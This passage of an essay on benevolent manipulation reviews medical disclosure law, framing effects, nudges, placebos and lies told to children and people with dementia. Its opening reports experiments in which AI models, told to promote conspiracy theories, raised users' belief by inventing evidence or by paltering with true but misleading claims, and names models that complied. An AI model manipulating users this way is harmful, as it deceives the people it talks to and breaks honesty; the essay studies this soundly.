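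Debunking did produce very large changes of mind more often, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard a conspiracy promoted. When the model was instructed to be accurate, debunking also worked more than twice as well as promotion. You would expect this from a method that engages people's reasoning, because someone who has to argue honestly should find it harder to defend something false. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a conspiracy under this instruction, it didn't try to, and often argued against it instead.

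The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to increase belief, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised it by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build models that resist such instructions, but not all of them had done so.

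Accuracy alone doesn't rule out manipulation. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as Ben did with his horror stories. The original debunking conversations could also have paltered, despite their 99.2% accuracy. The researchers had told the model to persuade people very effectively, and a fact-checker who rates each claim separately won't notice an omission like leaving out Fisher.

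Mistakes produced by manipulation can at least be reversed. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Nobody has shown that true beliefs would fall in the same way, and this correction was supported by the facts. But if Ana found out about Fisher on her own and realised that Ben had kept quiet about him, she might well decide that her brother was in on the hoax.

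## Doctors who frame, nudge or withhold for the patient's good

Doctors used to hide far more from their patients than Ben hid from Ana. In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed 219 physicians in Chicago, and 90% said they generally didn't tell cancer patients their diagnosis. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients in Saudi Arabia*, which reviews older surveys, reports another from 1960 in which only 16% of 5,000 physicians said they always told patients the diagnosis.

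These doctors were following a long tradition, which the American Medical Association's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) briefly describes. The association's 1847 code gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient.

Within a generation, doctors had reversed their policy. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. Staff who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply, but that can't explain the whole change, because even if everyone who didn't reply favoured concealment, 37% of the staff would still have preferred to tell.

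Doctors in both surveys said they relied mainly on clinical experience. Since experience led one generation to conceal and the next to disclose, it probably didn't show either which policy was better for patients. This is a problem for any defence of the old practice based on the harm view, because it depends on facts about harm that the doctors didn't have. According to the AMA report, little is known even now about how much alarming news harms patients, and detailed information has been found to ease their anxiety.

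The public was more divided than the doctors. In surveys from 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60% and 64% of Americans clearly agreed that a doctor should tell a person that they have cancer. A doctor who always told patients, or never did, without asking what they wanted would therefore have gone against many patients' wishes.

Some doctors still avoid the word "cancer". *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis*, a research review, describes doctors who say "growth" or "mass" instead. In one study it covers, 72% of patients wanted to hear the word "cancer", but only 53% of doctors used it.

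Hiding a diagnosis may not be manipulation. Stokke contrasts a doctor who lies to spare a patient from depression with one who tells a patient she will almost certainly go blind unless she exercises, when the risk is tiny. The second doctor is clearly using the lie to manipulate her, while the first may not be trying to change any decision. But a man who thinks he has an ulcer will make different plans for his work, his money and the time he has left than a man who knows he is dying, so even a comforting lie can take important decisions away from him.

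### Therapeutic privilege

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed permission to withhold information because disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. An American appeals court set out its basis in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). The patient, a nineteen-year-old, developed serious disabilities soon after a back operation. His surgeon knew that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis but, by the patient's account, didn't tell him. The surgeon thought telling him would have been unwise.

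The court accepted that a doctor may keep quiet about a risk when disclosing it would make the patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, complicate treatment, or cause psychological harm. But it required the doctor to produce evidence that this exception applied, and suggested that he might still have to tell a close relative. Nothing showed that this patient was unusually fragile, and the surgeon could have told the patient's mother. The court therefore left a jury to decide whether the surgeon's silence was reasonable.

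British law has a similar exception. The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, whose obstetrician hadn't told her about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician said it was her policy not to mention this risk, because women who knew about it would ask for caesareans.

The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The probability of harm alone doesn't determine whether a risk is material. In an Australian case the court discussed, an operation risked blinding a patient in one eye, which mattered much more to her because she was already blind in the other.

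A doctor may still withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. Montgomery's obstetrician couldn't use this exception, because she had feared what Montgomery would decide if she knew the risk, not that knowing it would make her ill.

Professional guidance is at least as strict. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows them to withhold information only in very exceptional circumstances. Under its *Decision making and consent*, the "serious harm" that can justify withholding must be more than the chance that the patient will get upset, refuse treatment or choose something else. The American Medical Association is stricter. It once allowed doctors to withhold information that posed a serious psychological threat to the patient, but now considers it unacceptable to do so without the patient's knowledge or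 consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't decide.

The GMC and the AMA both let doctors give bad news in stages. The GMC adds that a doctor who delays should tell the patient that there is more to discuss. This removes most of the trickery, because the patient can then ask to hear the rest. The AMA also recommends asking patients how much they want to know, preferably before the results arrive. If a patient says they would rather not hear the odds, a doctor who withholds them is doing what the patient asked.

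### Why fear of a refusal doesn't count

Suppose an operation raises a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 80%. If the surgeon describes the risks, there is a 1% chance that the shock will kill the patient and a 20% chance that he will refuse the operation. The possible shock lowers his chance of survival by at most 1 percentage point, while the possible refusal lowers it by 8 points, which is 20% of the 40 points he would lose by refusing. On the harm view, the surgeon therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent the refusal than the shock. But the judges in both countries and the GMC agree that only the shock could justify withholding the risks from him.

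The main reason is that the patient decides whether to refuse, but doesn't decide whether to be shocked. He may decide badly, but the point of telling him about the risk was to let him decide. In *Canterbury v Spence* the court added that hiding a risk to prevent a refusal "presumes instability or perversity for even the normal patient", which is close to the complaint that paternalism is insulting.

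Doctors have to disclose a risk when it might affect the patient's decision. If they could hide a risk whenever knowing about it might lead the patient to the wrong decision, they would have an excuse for silence in the cases where patients most need to know. A defender of the harm view who favours general rules could accept this argument, because patients who expected their doctors to hide risks would have less reason to trust them.

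The distinction is harder to draw when fear causes the refusal. A patient might be so terrified by a 1% risk of paralysis that he can't think about anything else. *Canterbury v Spence* allows a doctor to withhold a risk if hearing about it would prevent the patient from deciding rationally, but a doctor who dislikes the patient's choice may be too quick to call it irrational. Like Ben, she should ask whether she would still call the choice irrational if she liked it.

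### Survival rates and death rates

A doctor can also influence a decision without hiding anything. In a framing effect, people choose differently because someone has described the same facts differently. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, demonstrated this with 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. They asked everyone to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants saw these figures:

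| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same figures stated as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of those who read survival rates chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

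Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to how people compare the immediate risks. Cutting the risk of death from 10% to 0% seems like a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, though the two are the same. Radiation therefore looks better when the figures give the risk of death.

Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy rather than the chances of being alive at various times. A surgeon who avoids one framing effect may still produce another.

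### What is unavoidable about framing

Some defenders of nudges conclude that doctors can't be manipulating patients just by choosing how to frame the odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, a doctor has to give the survival rate, the death rate or both, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Since she will influence the patient whatever she does, she may as well influence him for the better.

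Jones wasn't entitled to bump his rival out of the door just because the subway car was crowded, though. Similarly, a surgeon has to use some words, but she doesn't have to choose them to get the patient to agree. She could follow a standard leaflet, or ask him which figures he finds clearer.

The reply is less convincing once the surgeon knows about framing. If she has to put one figure first, she can foresee which way each order will push the patient, and it would be odd to require her to ignore this or toss a coin. Jones may likewise choose to lean away from a passenger with a broken arm. So the argument has some force for the choices she still has when giving both rates, such as their order, but it gives her no reason to leave one out.

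A surgeon who hopes her patient will choose an operation may gain little by leaving out the death rate. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates, as were people who saw only survival rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review, describes a similar result for a toxic but effective treatment, which people found less desirable when they read only the negative version than when they read the positive or the mixed one. These were mostly imaginary choices, and frightened patients may react differently.

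### Defaults at the end of life

Doctors can also nudge patients with defaults. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues published a trial of advance directives, the forms on which people record what care they want if they become too ill to decide. They gave each of 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions. One had care aimed at comfort already ticked, another had care aimed at extending life ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Patients could change any answer.

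When the form had the comfort option already ticked, 77% of patients chose comfort, compared with 61% when neither option was ticked and 43% when the life-extending option was. The difference between the two defaults was 34 percentage points.

The unavoidability argument is weaker here than for survival rates, because the blank form was available and people managed to fill it in. A hospital needs some policy for patients who never fill in a form, but it doesn't have to tick boxes for those who do.

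Halpern and colleagues suggested that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care. If so, a default doesn't overrule a considered decision, as Ben overruled Ana's. But then a doctor also can't defend the default as what patients really want. If a patient hasn't made up her mind, it would be better to talk to her about her fears and hopes than to rely on the default.

### Whether patients can resist a nudge

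Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Hadley Burroughs argued in 2012 that nudges in health care don't all raise the same ethical issues. They examined what mattered morally in each of several methods, including defaults, incentives, social norms and appeals to emotion. This approach seems right. A text message that reminds a patient about an appointment and a leaflet designed to make her ashamed of her weight may both count as nudges, but only the leaflet is likely to be manipulative.

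Yashar Saghai proposed a more general test in 2013, under which an influence counts as a nudge only if the person could easily resist it. She must be able to notice the pressure and hold back from what it prompts her to do, and her circumstances mustn't make either difficult. An influence that fails this test doesn't really preserve her freedom of choice, even if all her options remain open.

The wording of survival rates swayed even the physicians in the 1982 experiment, who could easily have worked out that 90 percent survival means 10 percent mortality. Few people think to check for a framing effect, and someone who has just learned that he has cancer is in a poor position to start. A surgeon who relies on the patient not doing the subtraction therefore has a weak defence if she says that he could have done it.

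Defenders of clinical nudging justify it in different ways. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2013 that nudging can be compatible with informed consent, and so might let doctors help patients choose well without overriding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wilkinson, Sunstein, and Nys and Engelen among those who think nudges can sometimes be justified even when they are manipulative.

The more modest defence is easier to believe, but a doctor who relies on it must explain why she needed to manipulate the patient. Usually she could just tell him what she recommends. In the Montgomery case, the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor who prefers one treatment should make sure the patient knows the case for and against each, then explain her preference. The GMC also expects doctors to notice how their preferences affect the language they use.

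### A surgeon who mentions only survival

Suppose Leo has lung cancer, and the figures from the experiment apply to him. His surgeon thinks he should have the operation. She tells him that 90% of patients survive it and doesn't mention that 10% die, because she knows that would put him off. She gives him the later figures as survival rates too. Leo has the operation and lives another fifteen years.

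On the harm view, the surgeon did nothing wrong if she had good reason to expect surgery to be better for Leo. But what is better for him depends partly on what he cares about. If he mainly wants to see his daughter get married in eleven months, radiation gives him the better chance, because 77 out of 100 patients are alive a year after radiation, compared with 68 after surgery. CancerNetwork, a website for cancer specialists, describes how doctors in the era of concealment treated medical benefit and benefit to the patient as the same thing. If the surgeon makes that mistake, she may harm Leo by his own standards, even though surgery gives him a better chance of living five years.

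On the autonomy view, it matters whether the wording took the decision away from Leo. Going by the experiment, 82 of 100 patients like him would choose surgery after hearing survival rates, and 56 after hearing death rates. If hearing survival rates instead of death rates never puts anyone off surgery, 56 would choose it either way, 18 would choose radiation either way, and the other 26 would choose surgery because of how the surgeon put it. If autonomy requires choices to respond to reasons, she has damaged the autonomy of those 26 at most. Neither she nor Leo can tell whether he is one of them.

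She may not even have made these 26 less autonomous, because if she had quoted only death rates, the wording would have led them to choose radiation. To help them decide for themselves, she would have to give both survival and death rates, and perhaps point out that people react to them differently.

On the respect view, it matters why she chose her words. If she picked the survival rate to get agreement, she treated all 100 patients as people to steer, including the 18 who chose radiation anyway. If she picked it because the hospital's leaflet uses survival rates, she may have been careless, but she wasn't trying to steer anyone. So the same sentence can be disrespectful from one surgeon but not from another, even though its effects on welfare and autonomy are the same.

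A defender of the surgeon might say that she was correcting a bias, because "10% die" frightens people more than it should. By Noggle's 1996 standard, she would then not be manipulating Leo, since she would be moving his fear closer to what she thinks the facts warrant. But the experiment shows only that at least one of the wordings produces the wrong amount of fear, not which one. If she thinks the death rate will frighten Leo too much, she can tell him the rate and explain why the operation is still worth it.

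If she could have done that with the same result, the respect view best explains why she should have. Leo's complaint is fairly mild, though, because her figures were accurate and she left him free to ask for more. He also has no claim in court, since under *Canterbury v Spence* a patient can't sue over an undisclosed risk unless it occurs and injures him. The court said this was so "however unpardonable" the doctor's silence, which suggests that the judges could imagine a doctor wronging a patient without harming him.

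### Placebos

Doctors who prescribed sugar pills as medicine had a better excuse than Leo's surgeon, because the treatment seemed to depend on the lie. If a patient feels better only because she thinks the pill contains a drug, the doctor can't tell her the truth and still help her.

Expectations affect how patients feel. *Flipping Patients and Frames* (Zukier, 2017) describes studies in which doctors gave five common painkillers either openly or without the patient's awareness. The drugs relieved significantly more pain when patients knew they were getting them. A doctor who says "this should help" when giving a real painkiller can use the patient's expectations to relieve her pain without deceiving her.

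Sugar pills are a harder test, but they too may work without a lie. In a 2010 trial, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave placebos to people with irritable bowel syndrome and told them that the pills contained no active ingredient. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of a group who got similar attention but no pills. The trial didn't compare open placebos with concealed ones. Anthony Lembo and colleagues did so in 2021, telling some patients that they would get either a placebo or peppermint oil. The open placebo worked about as well as the concealed one, and better than no pills.

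These patients were judging their own symptoms, and nobody should expect a placebo given openly to shrink a tumour. The patients given concealed placebos knew they might be taking one, so confidently telling patients that a placebo is a real drug could conceivably work better than either approach. Giving placebos openly can also involve deception. Kaptchuk's team told patients that placebos often help, and a doctor who exaggerated this to raise a patient's hopes would be misleading her about the evidence rather than the pill.

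For conditions like this one, a doctor who lies about a placebo can no longer assume that the lie is necessary. Even if concealment turned out to work a little better, she could ask the patient beforehand whether he would mind getting a placebo at some point without knowing when. He would then have agreed to not knowing what was in a particular pill.

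## Tricks and untruths in the care of children and people with dementia

Parents and carers often use tricks to get young children and people with advanced dementia washed, fed and safely home. A patient can agree in advance to take a placebo without knowing when, but a three-year-old can't give that kind of consent, and someone with advanced dementia may forget within hours that they were asked.

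These cases are easy for defenders of the harm view, who ask only whether the trick leaves the child or the patient better off. Often it does, since a father knows better than his two-year-old whether to drink bleach. For defenders of the autonomy view, there is little self-government for the trick to damage, at least for now. The cases are harder for the respect view. Its objection to what Ben did was that he worked on Ana instead of reasoning with her, but nobody can reason a two-year-old out of drinking bleach. *The problem of the Kantian line* describes a more general version of this problem. If people matter because they are rational, we seem to have no duties to small children at all, which is very hard to believe.

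### Choices that aren't yet a child's own

Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, thinks the basic reason to treat children differently can't be that they choose badly, because adults also choose badly and that doesn't entitle other people to take over. Howard Cohen, who defends equal rights for children, compares a child to an adult who doesn't understand a complicated financial decision. Other people may advise the adult but may not impose their advice.

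Schapiro answers that children can't yet make choices that are their own, whether good or bad. The idea comes from Kant. Instinct determines what an animal does, but an adult can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Toddlers have only begun to do this. So when a father won't let his two-year-old wear thin pyjamas on a freezing night, he is mostly overruling an impulse. If he did the same to his wife, she could fairly object that he was treating her like a child.

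Schapiro compares childhood with severe depression. Suppose a depressed friend is about to quit a job she normally enjoys. You offer to drive her to work but instead take her somewhere that usually makes her feel better. On Schapiro's view, you can defend the trick only if the depression has taken over, so that the decision to quit isn't really hers. It isn't enough that quitting would be a mistake. The comparison extends to children because they are not yet themselves.

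Similarly, adults are sometimes justified in keeping frightening facts from children, because fear takes over before a child can form a view of her own. The risk that she would weigh the facts badly is not enough to justify it, since doctors owe adult patients the truth even if the patients may weigh it badly.

This still limits how adults may use their authority. For a child who can't govern herself, being ruled by an adult is no better in itself than being ruled by instinct, so adults have to earn their authority by protecting her interests and helping her become able to govern herself. Schapiro adds that adults should, as far as possible, present their restrictions as principles that the child could one day adopt. A mother does this when she says "we don't hit people, because it hurts them", even if her son doesn't quite follow. Falsely threatening to call the police fails this standard,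 because she has made up a rule that he will later have to unlearn.

Schapiro's sharp line between adults and children is less convincing for teenagers. If Ana is fourteen, has read the health warnings and has decided to smoke anyway, her choice looks a lot like an adult's. Schapiro once suggested that children acquire authority over their lives one area at a time, but later came to think that adults have authority over children in general and should use it to determine how much freedom each child can handle. The earlier view seems to fit a fourteen-year-old better.

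Even if Ana's parents may decide whether she smokes, that doesn't mean they may trick her. They can use their authority honestly, by taking the cigarettes away and telling her why. Similarly, a mother whose toddler won't leave the playground can pick him up and carry him. Ben has no such authority over an adult sister, so in one respect parents have less excuse for tricks than he does.

### Keeping a child's future open

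In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that a child can't exercise until adulthood but that other people can violate in advance. A small child can't yet exercise the right to choose a religion, for example, but others can close off that choice before the child grows up. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust" and the whole set the child's right to an open future. He compared them to a two-month-old's right to walk down the pavement, which someone would violate now by cutting off the baby's legs.

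The idea helps show which tricks are worst. Suppose two farmers want their daughter to take over the farm, so they tell her she is bad at maths, although she is gifted at it. This is much worse than telling her that the sweet shop is closed, because it may determine what she does with her life. The idea also gives Ben a better defence if Ana is fourteen, since addiction would probably limit her future choices more than a few lurid stories would.

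Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg never showed that children have a right to an open future. Cutting off a baby's legs is wrong even without such a right, because the baby already has a right not to be mutilated. And respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. So the fact that a child will one day make her own decisions doesn't show that adults must already treat those decisions as hers.

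It is also unclear how open the future has to be. Parents can't keep every option open, because the hours a child spends learning the violin are hours she can't spend swimming. Millum points out that if she has a right only to a reasonable range of options, we need some other moral standard to decide which ones.

If Millum is right, a small child's autonomy is mainly something to promote, because there isn't yet much of it to honour. On the autonomy view, parents' tricks are therefore fairly easy to justify, but some are easier to justify than others. One father might pretend he can't work out how to share twelve biscuits among four people, so that his daughter will show him. Another might tell his daughter that there are no biscuits left. Both say something false for their child's good, but the first gets his daughter to think and won't need the trick for long, while the second makes the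 decision for his daughter and will have to do so again the next day.

Most parental tricks are more like the second. That matters little when a child is two and has hardly any judgment to replace, but it matters more each year. Parents seem to agree. In a study described in *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and Heyman, 2024), parents approved less of lying to prevent risky behaviour as children got older, because they wanted the children to learn to make such decisions themselves.

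### How often parents lie, and what happens to the children

In *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the U.S. and China* (2013), Heyman, Hsu and colleagues asked 114 American and 85 Chinese parents whether they had ever told their children lies like 16 listed examples, all meant to get a child to do something. They found that 84% of the Americans and 98% of the Chinese had told at least one. The most common lie in both countries was a false threat to leave the child behind, which at least two-thirds of parents in each had used. Yet on average parents disapproved of these lies, rating them 2.0 in the United States and 2.3 in China on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

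These percentages are for parents who had ever told such a lie, so they don't show that most parents lie often. In another survey, which Setoh and colleagues cite, 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said it happened often. Many of the lies also aren't benevolent. A father who falsely says he has no money with him may just want to leave the shop. *The honest truth about lying parents* (2025), based on interviews with 40 Dutch caregivers, sorts parents' lies into 11 types, including lies that protect a parent's privacy or make the parent look better.

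The harm view permits these lies only if they don't do more harm than good. Setoh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes*, asked 379 young adults in Singapore which of the 16 lies they remembered from childhood. Those who remembered more of them also lied more to their own parents (a correlation of 0.18), and reported more aggression and rule-breaking (0.19) and more psychopathic traits (0.12). The correlation with anxiety, depression and withdrawal was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. These correlations are all weak. Even at 0.19, differences in remembered lies account for less than 4% of the variation in aggression and rule-breaking.

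The kind of lie seems to matter. Setoh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset on childhood exposure to parenting by lying*, give separate correlations for each category:

| Lies about | Aggression and rule-breaking | Anxiety, depression and withdrawal | Psychopathic traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving or staying | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Misbehaviour | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Eating | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
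| Spending money | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Correlations of 0.10 or less aren't statistically significant in a sample this size, so lies about money had no clear link with any of the problems. The first two categories include most of the frightening threats, such as to leave the child to a kidnapper or throw her into the sea. Perhaps frightening children does more damage than deceiving them. But the categories are mixed, since lies about misbehaviour also include the claim that a liar's nose grows longer.

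None of this shows that the lies caused the problems. Adults who get on badly with their parents may remember more of the lies they were told, and difficult children may drive their parents to lie more. In their 2024 review, Setoh and colleagues add that parents who lie may also have poor self-control, which could affect their children in other ways. Times Higher Education's *Parenting by lying linked to more lie-telling in children* (2024) reports a study of 564 parent-child pairs in Singapore that asked children and parents at the time rather than relying on distant memories. It also found that children who had been told more lies were more likely to lie to their parents, but it doesn't show whether the parents' lying or the children's came first.

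Experiments give better evidence about causes. In a 2014 experiment by Hays and Carver, children aged five to seven were more likely to lie about cheating in a game if the experimenter had lied to them first. But the experimenter was a stranger and the effect was immediate, so we may learn little from it about the effects of living with parents who lie for years.

A defender of the harm view can therefore say that most small lies about sweets are probably harmless. The false threat to leave a child behind is different because it works only if the child believes, even briefly, that her mother would abandon her. Believing that is a harm in itself, however she turns out as an adult.

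### Untruths, hidden pills and false bus stops

Carers often use the term "therapeutic untruth" for a lie meant to calm someone with dementia or get them to accept help. In a 2006 survey of 112 British care staff by Ian James and colleagues, nearly all admitted to lying to residents. *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, found that most had done so too. Their reasons included calming agitated patients, getting them to eat or take medicine, and stopping them from leaving the building.

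Some carers deceive people without saying anything. A care home in Düsseldorf put up a replica bus stop outside because residents who wanted to go home kept wandering off. No bus ever comes. The residents sit and wait, and after a while someone invites them in for coffee.

Others hide medicine in food or drink. In a 2005 study of Norwegian nursing homes, Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal found that staff had done this within the past week to 11% of residents in ordinary units and 17% in special dementia units. They recorded it in the patient's notes in only 40% of cases.

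Covert medication is usually more serious than the bus stop, because it takes away the person's chance to refuse something that will affect his body. His refusal may also reveal a problem. A man might spit out a tablet because he dislikes the taste or because it is making him sick, and the staff won't find out which if they crush it into his jam.

Carers who justify these tricks and untruths by their benefits often don't know what the benefits are. In *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) point out that people call lies therapeutic without evidence of how they judge this. They also note that earlier researchers hadn't observed carers telling the lies or studied how the lies affected the people who heard them.

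Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. All of them considered it unacceptable to lie deliberately to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances. Strictly speaking this is inconsistent, because a white lie is also meant to deceive, but they probably meant that the motive and the stakes matter. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* likewise reports that people with dementia condone untruths that are in the person's best interests. But people who can discuss the question in a focus group are rarely the ones whose carers lie to them most, so their answers are closer to advance wishes than to reports of what being lied to is like.

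### A widow who asks for her husband

Ruth is 86 and has moderate dementia. Her husband, Frank, died six years ago. Most afternoons she asks her daughter Helen when he will be home.

Helen could tell Ruth that her husband is dead. Ruth sometimes hears this as news, weeps, and forgets it within the hour, so she could grieve again each time she is told. On other days she might say "Oh yes, of course he is" and ask for her tea, in which case the truth would do no harm.

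Helen could say that Frank is at work. This calms Ruth for a while, but when it gets dark she may start to worry that he has had an accident. Everyone else who looks after her also has to remember the story.

Or Helen could say, "You're missing him. Tell me how you two met." This is still somewhat manipulative, because Helen lets Ruth keep thinking that Frank is alive and is partly trying to avoid the question. But she says nothing false, and if Ruth mainly wants comfort, Helen gives it to her. It stops being a good answer if Ruth says, "Don't fob me off. Is he dead?" Ruth has then asked clearly and wants to know, so Helen should probably tell her gently and stay with her.

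If the lie and the conversation about Frank would calm Ruth equally well, the conversation still seems better. The harm view can't explain this, because Ruth's welfare is the same in both cases. The autonomy view doesn't help much either, because Helen's lie may not affect any decision Ruth could otherwise have made.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin suggests that lying is pro tanto wrong because it abuses assertion, whose function is to give evidence of what the speaker believes. This fits Ruth's case, since she can't follow a long argument but can ask her daughter a question and rely on the answer. A defender of the respect view can say that this is enough to give Helen a reason not to lie to her, even if Ruth will never again be a full reasoner. But this reason isn't very strong. If nothing else would stop Ruth from sobbing, it would be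 hard to blame Helen for saying that Frank was at work.

### Earlier wishes and present ones

Now suppose that ten years ago, after watching her own mother decline, Ruth said to Helen, "If I end up like that, don't lie to me, however much it upsets me."

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give this request a lot of weight. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own standards. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin thought that if she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment in that condition, doctors should respect it. He argued that someone in Margo's condition can no longer see her life as a whole, so her present wishes don't have the authority of her earlier ones.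 By the same reasoning, Helen should tell Ruth the truth.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who make such requests may know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that many people don't care much about giving their lives an overall shape. She thought the patient's present interests should come first if they conflict with the earlier wishes. When Ruth made her request, she may have imagined nurses humouring her, but not that she would be told every afternoon that Frank is dead.

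Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had underestimated people like Margo. Many people with Alzheimer's disease still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values honesty thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may think less of herself if she fails to live up to it. She doesn't need to remember her whole life to feel this way. She may need other people's help to work out how to act on her values.

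On this view, Helen should pay attention to what Ruth still cares about. If Ruth gets angry when people fob her off, she may value honesty now, and Helen has a reason to be truthful that doesn't depend on a conversation from ten years ago. If she shows no sign of minding, the old request is weaker evidence of what matters to her. Dworkin could reply that Ruth made the request because she feared she would stop minding. This reply is strong when the earlier wish was well informed and firmly held. But Ruth's wish was about how people should talk to her, and it seems harsh to make her grieve every day for the sake of a principle she no longer recognises.

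### What someone can still decide

A person with dementia may lose the ability to make some decisions before others. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if a mental impairment prevents her from understanding the relevant information, retaining it long enough to decide, weighing it, or communicating her choice. Ruth may be unable to decide whether to sell her house but able to decide whether she wants a bath. She may also be able to make a decision at ten in the morning that she can't make by five.

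Dementia alone doesn't justify tricking someone. If Ruth, who has dementia, understands that a tablet is for her heart and that she may become ill without it, and she still refuses it, her carers may not hide it in her yoghurt. She is then a competent patient, and doctors may withhold information from competent patients only in rare cases.

Suppose a man really can't understand what his tablet is for. He needs it but spits it out, so the nurses hide it in his jam. This may well be right, but many people would still feel uneasy. One reason is that the nurses could be wrong about what he understands. Another is that hiding the tablet saves them time, so they may stop looking for a better way to give it to him.

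Even if neither of these worries applies, it would be better if he took the tablet willingly from a nurse who sat down and sang with him first. One explanation is that refusing food and medicine is among the few ways he still has to control what happens to him. He could push away the hand of a nurse who openly insisted on the tablet, but he can't refuse a tablet he doesn't know is in the jam. This explains the difference better than Gerald Dworkin's point about assertion, which doesn't apply because nobody has told the man anything false.

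## Whether well-meaning manipulators can be trusted to know best

Nurses who hide a tablet in a man's jam may be wrong about what he can understand, and Ben may be wrong about what is good for Ana. The original case stipulated that quitting leaves her better off, but real manipulators have no such guarantee. If they are often mistaken, we have a reason to object to benevolent manipulation even if all that matters is how well people's lives go.

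### Mill on who knows best

The classic version of this argument is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for her own good. Among his reasons are that she cares more about her own life than almost anyone else does and knows far more about it. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions" (Mill, quoted in the New York Review of Books), which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. Even if most smokers wish they had never started, Ben doesn't know whether Ana feels that way.

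Mill also thought that people develop and use their best capacities by choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he believed that a good life includes forming, revising and carrying out your own plans. If he was right, Ana loses something when Ben takes over a decision, even if he decides better than she would have.

The first two reasons have exceptions. Lichtenberg (2016) points out in *For Your Own Good* that Mill overlooks people like your mother, who may care about you as much as you do. She adds that people may know their own feelings best but are often wrong about their circumstances. For example, many smokers judge the statistical risks accurately, but researchers have found that some think they are personally less likely to get lung cancer than the average non-smoker. If Ana is one of these smokers, Ben understands her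 prospects better than she does, though she still knows better than he does how much she would miss cigarettes. Mark White has claimed that only we can know that our choices are bad. An Independent Institute review replies that friends and relatives sometimes can too, which seems right.

Mill didn't apply his principle to children or to adults whose ability to reason is very limited, so it doesn't forbid stopping a toddler from drinking bleach. He also wrote mainly about compulsion. Jonathan Riley argues that Mill's supposed ban on paternalism is absolute only for coercing competent people. On his reading, Mill's main argument is that a competent person is the best judge of her own good if she has the readily available information, which other people may have to give her through advice and warnings. So Ben may certainly warn Ana, but whether he may use only horror stories to do it is a further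 question.

Still, what Ben knows about Ana doesn't depend on how he interferes. If he is wrong about what is good for her, frightening her into giving up cigarettes is as much a mistake as taking them away.

### Sunstein's welfarist case

Cass Sunstein argues that, for a welfarist, manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion have the same fault. They replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, who probably know more, with those of outsiders who lack critical information.

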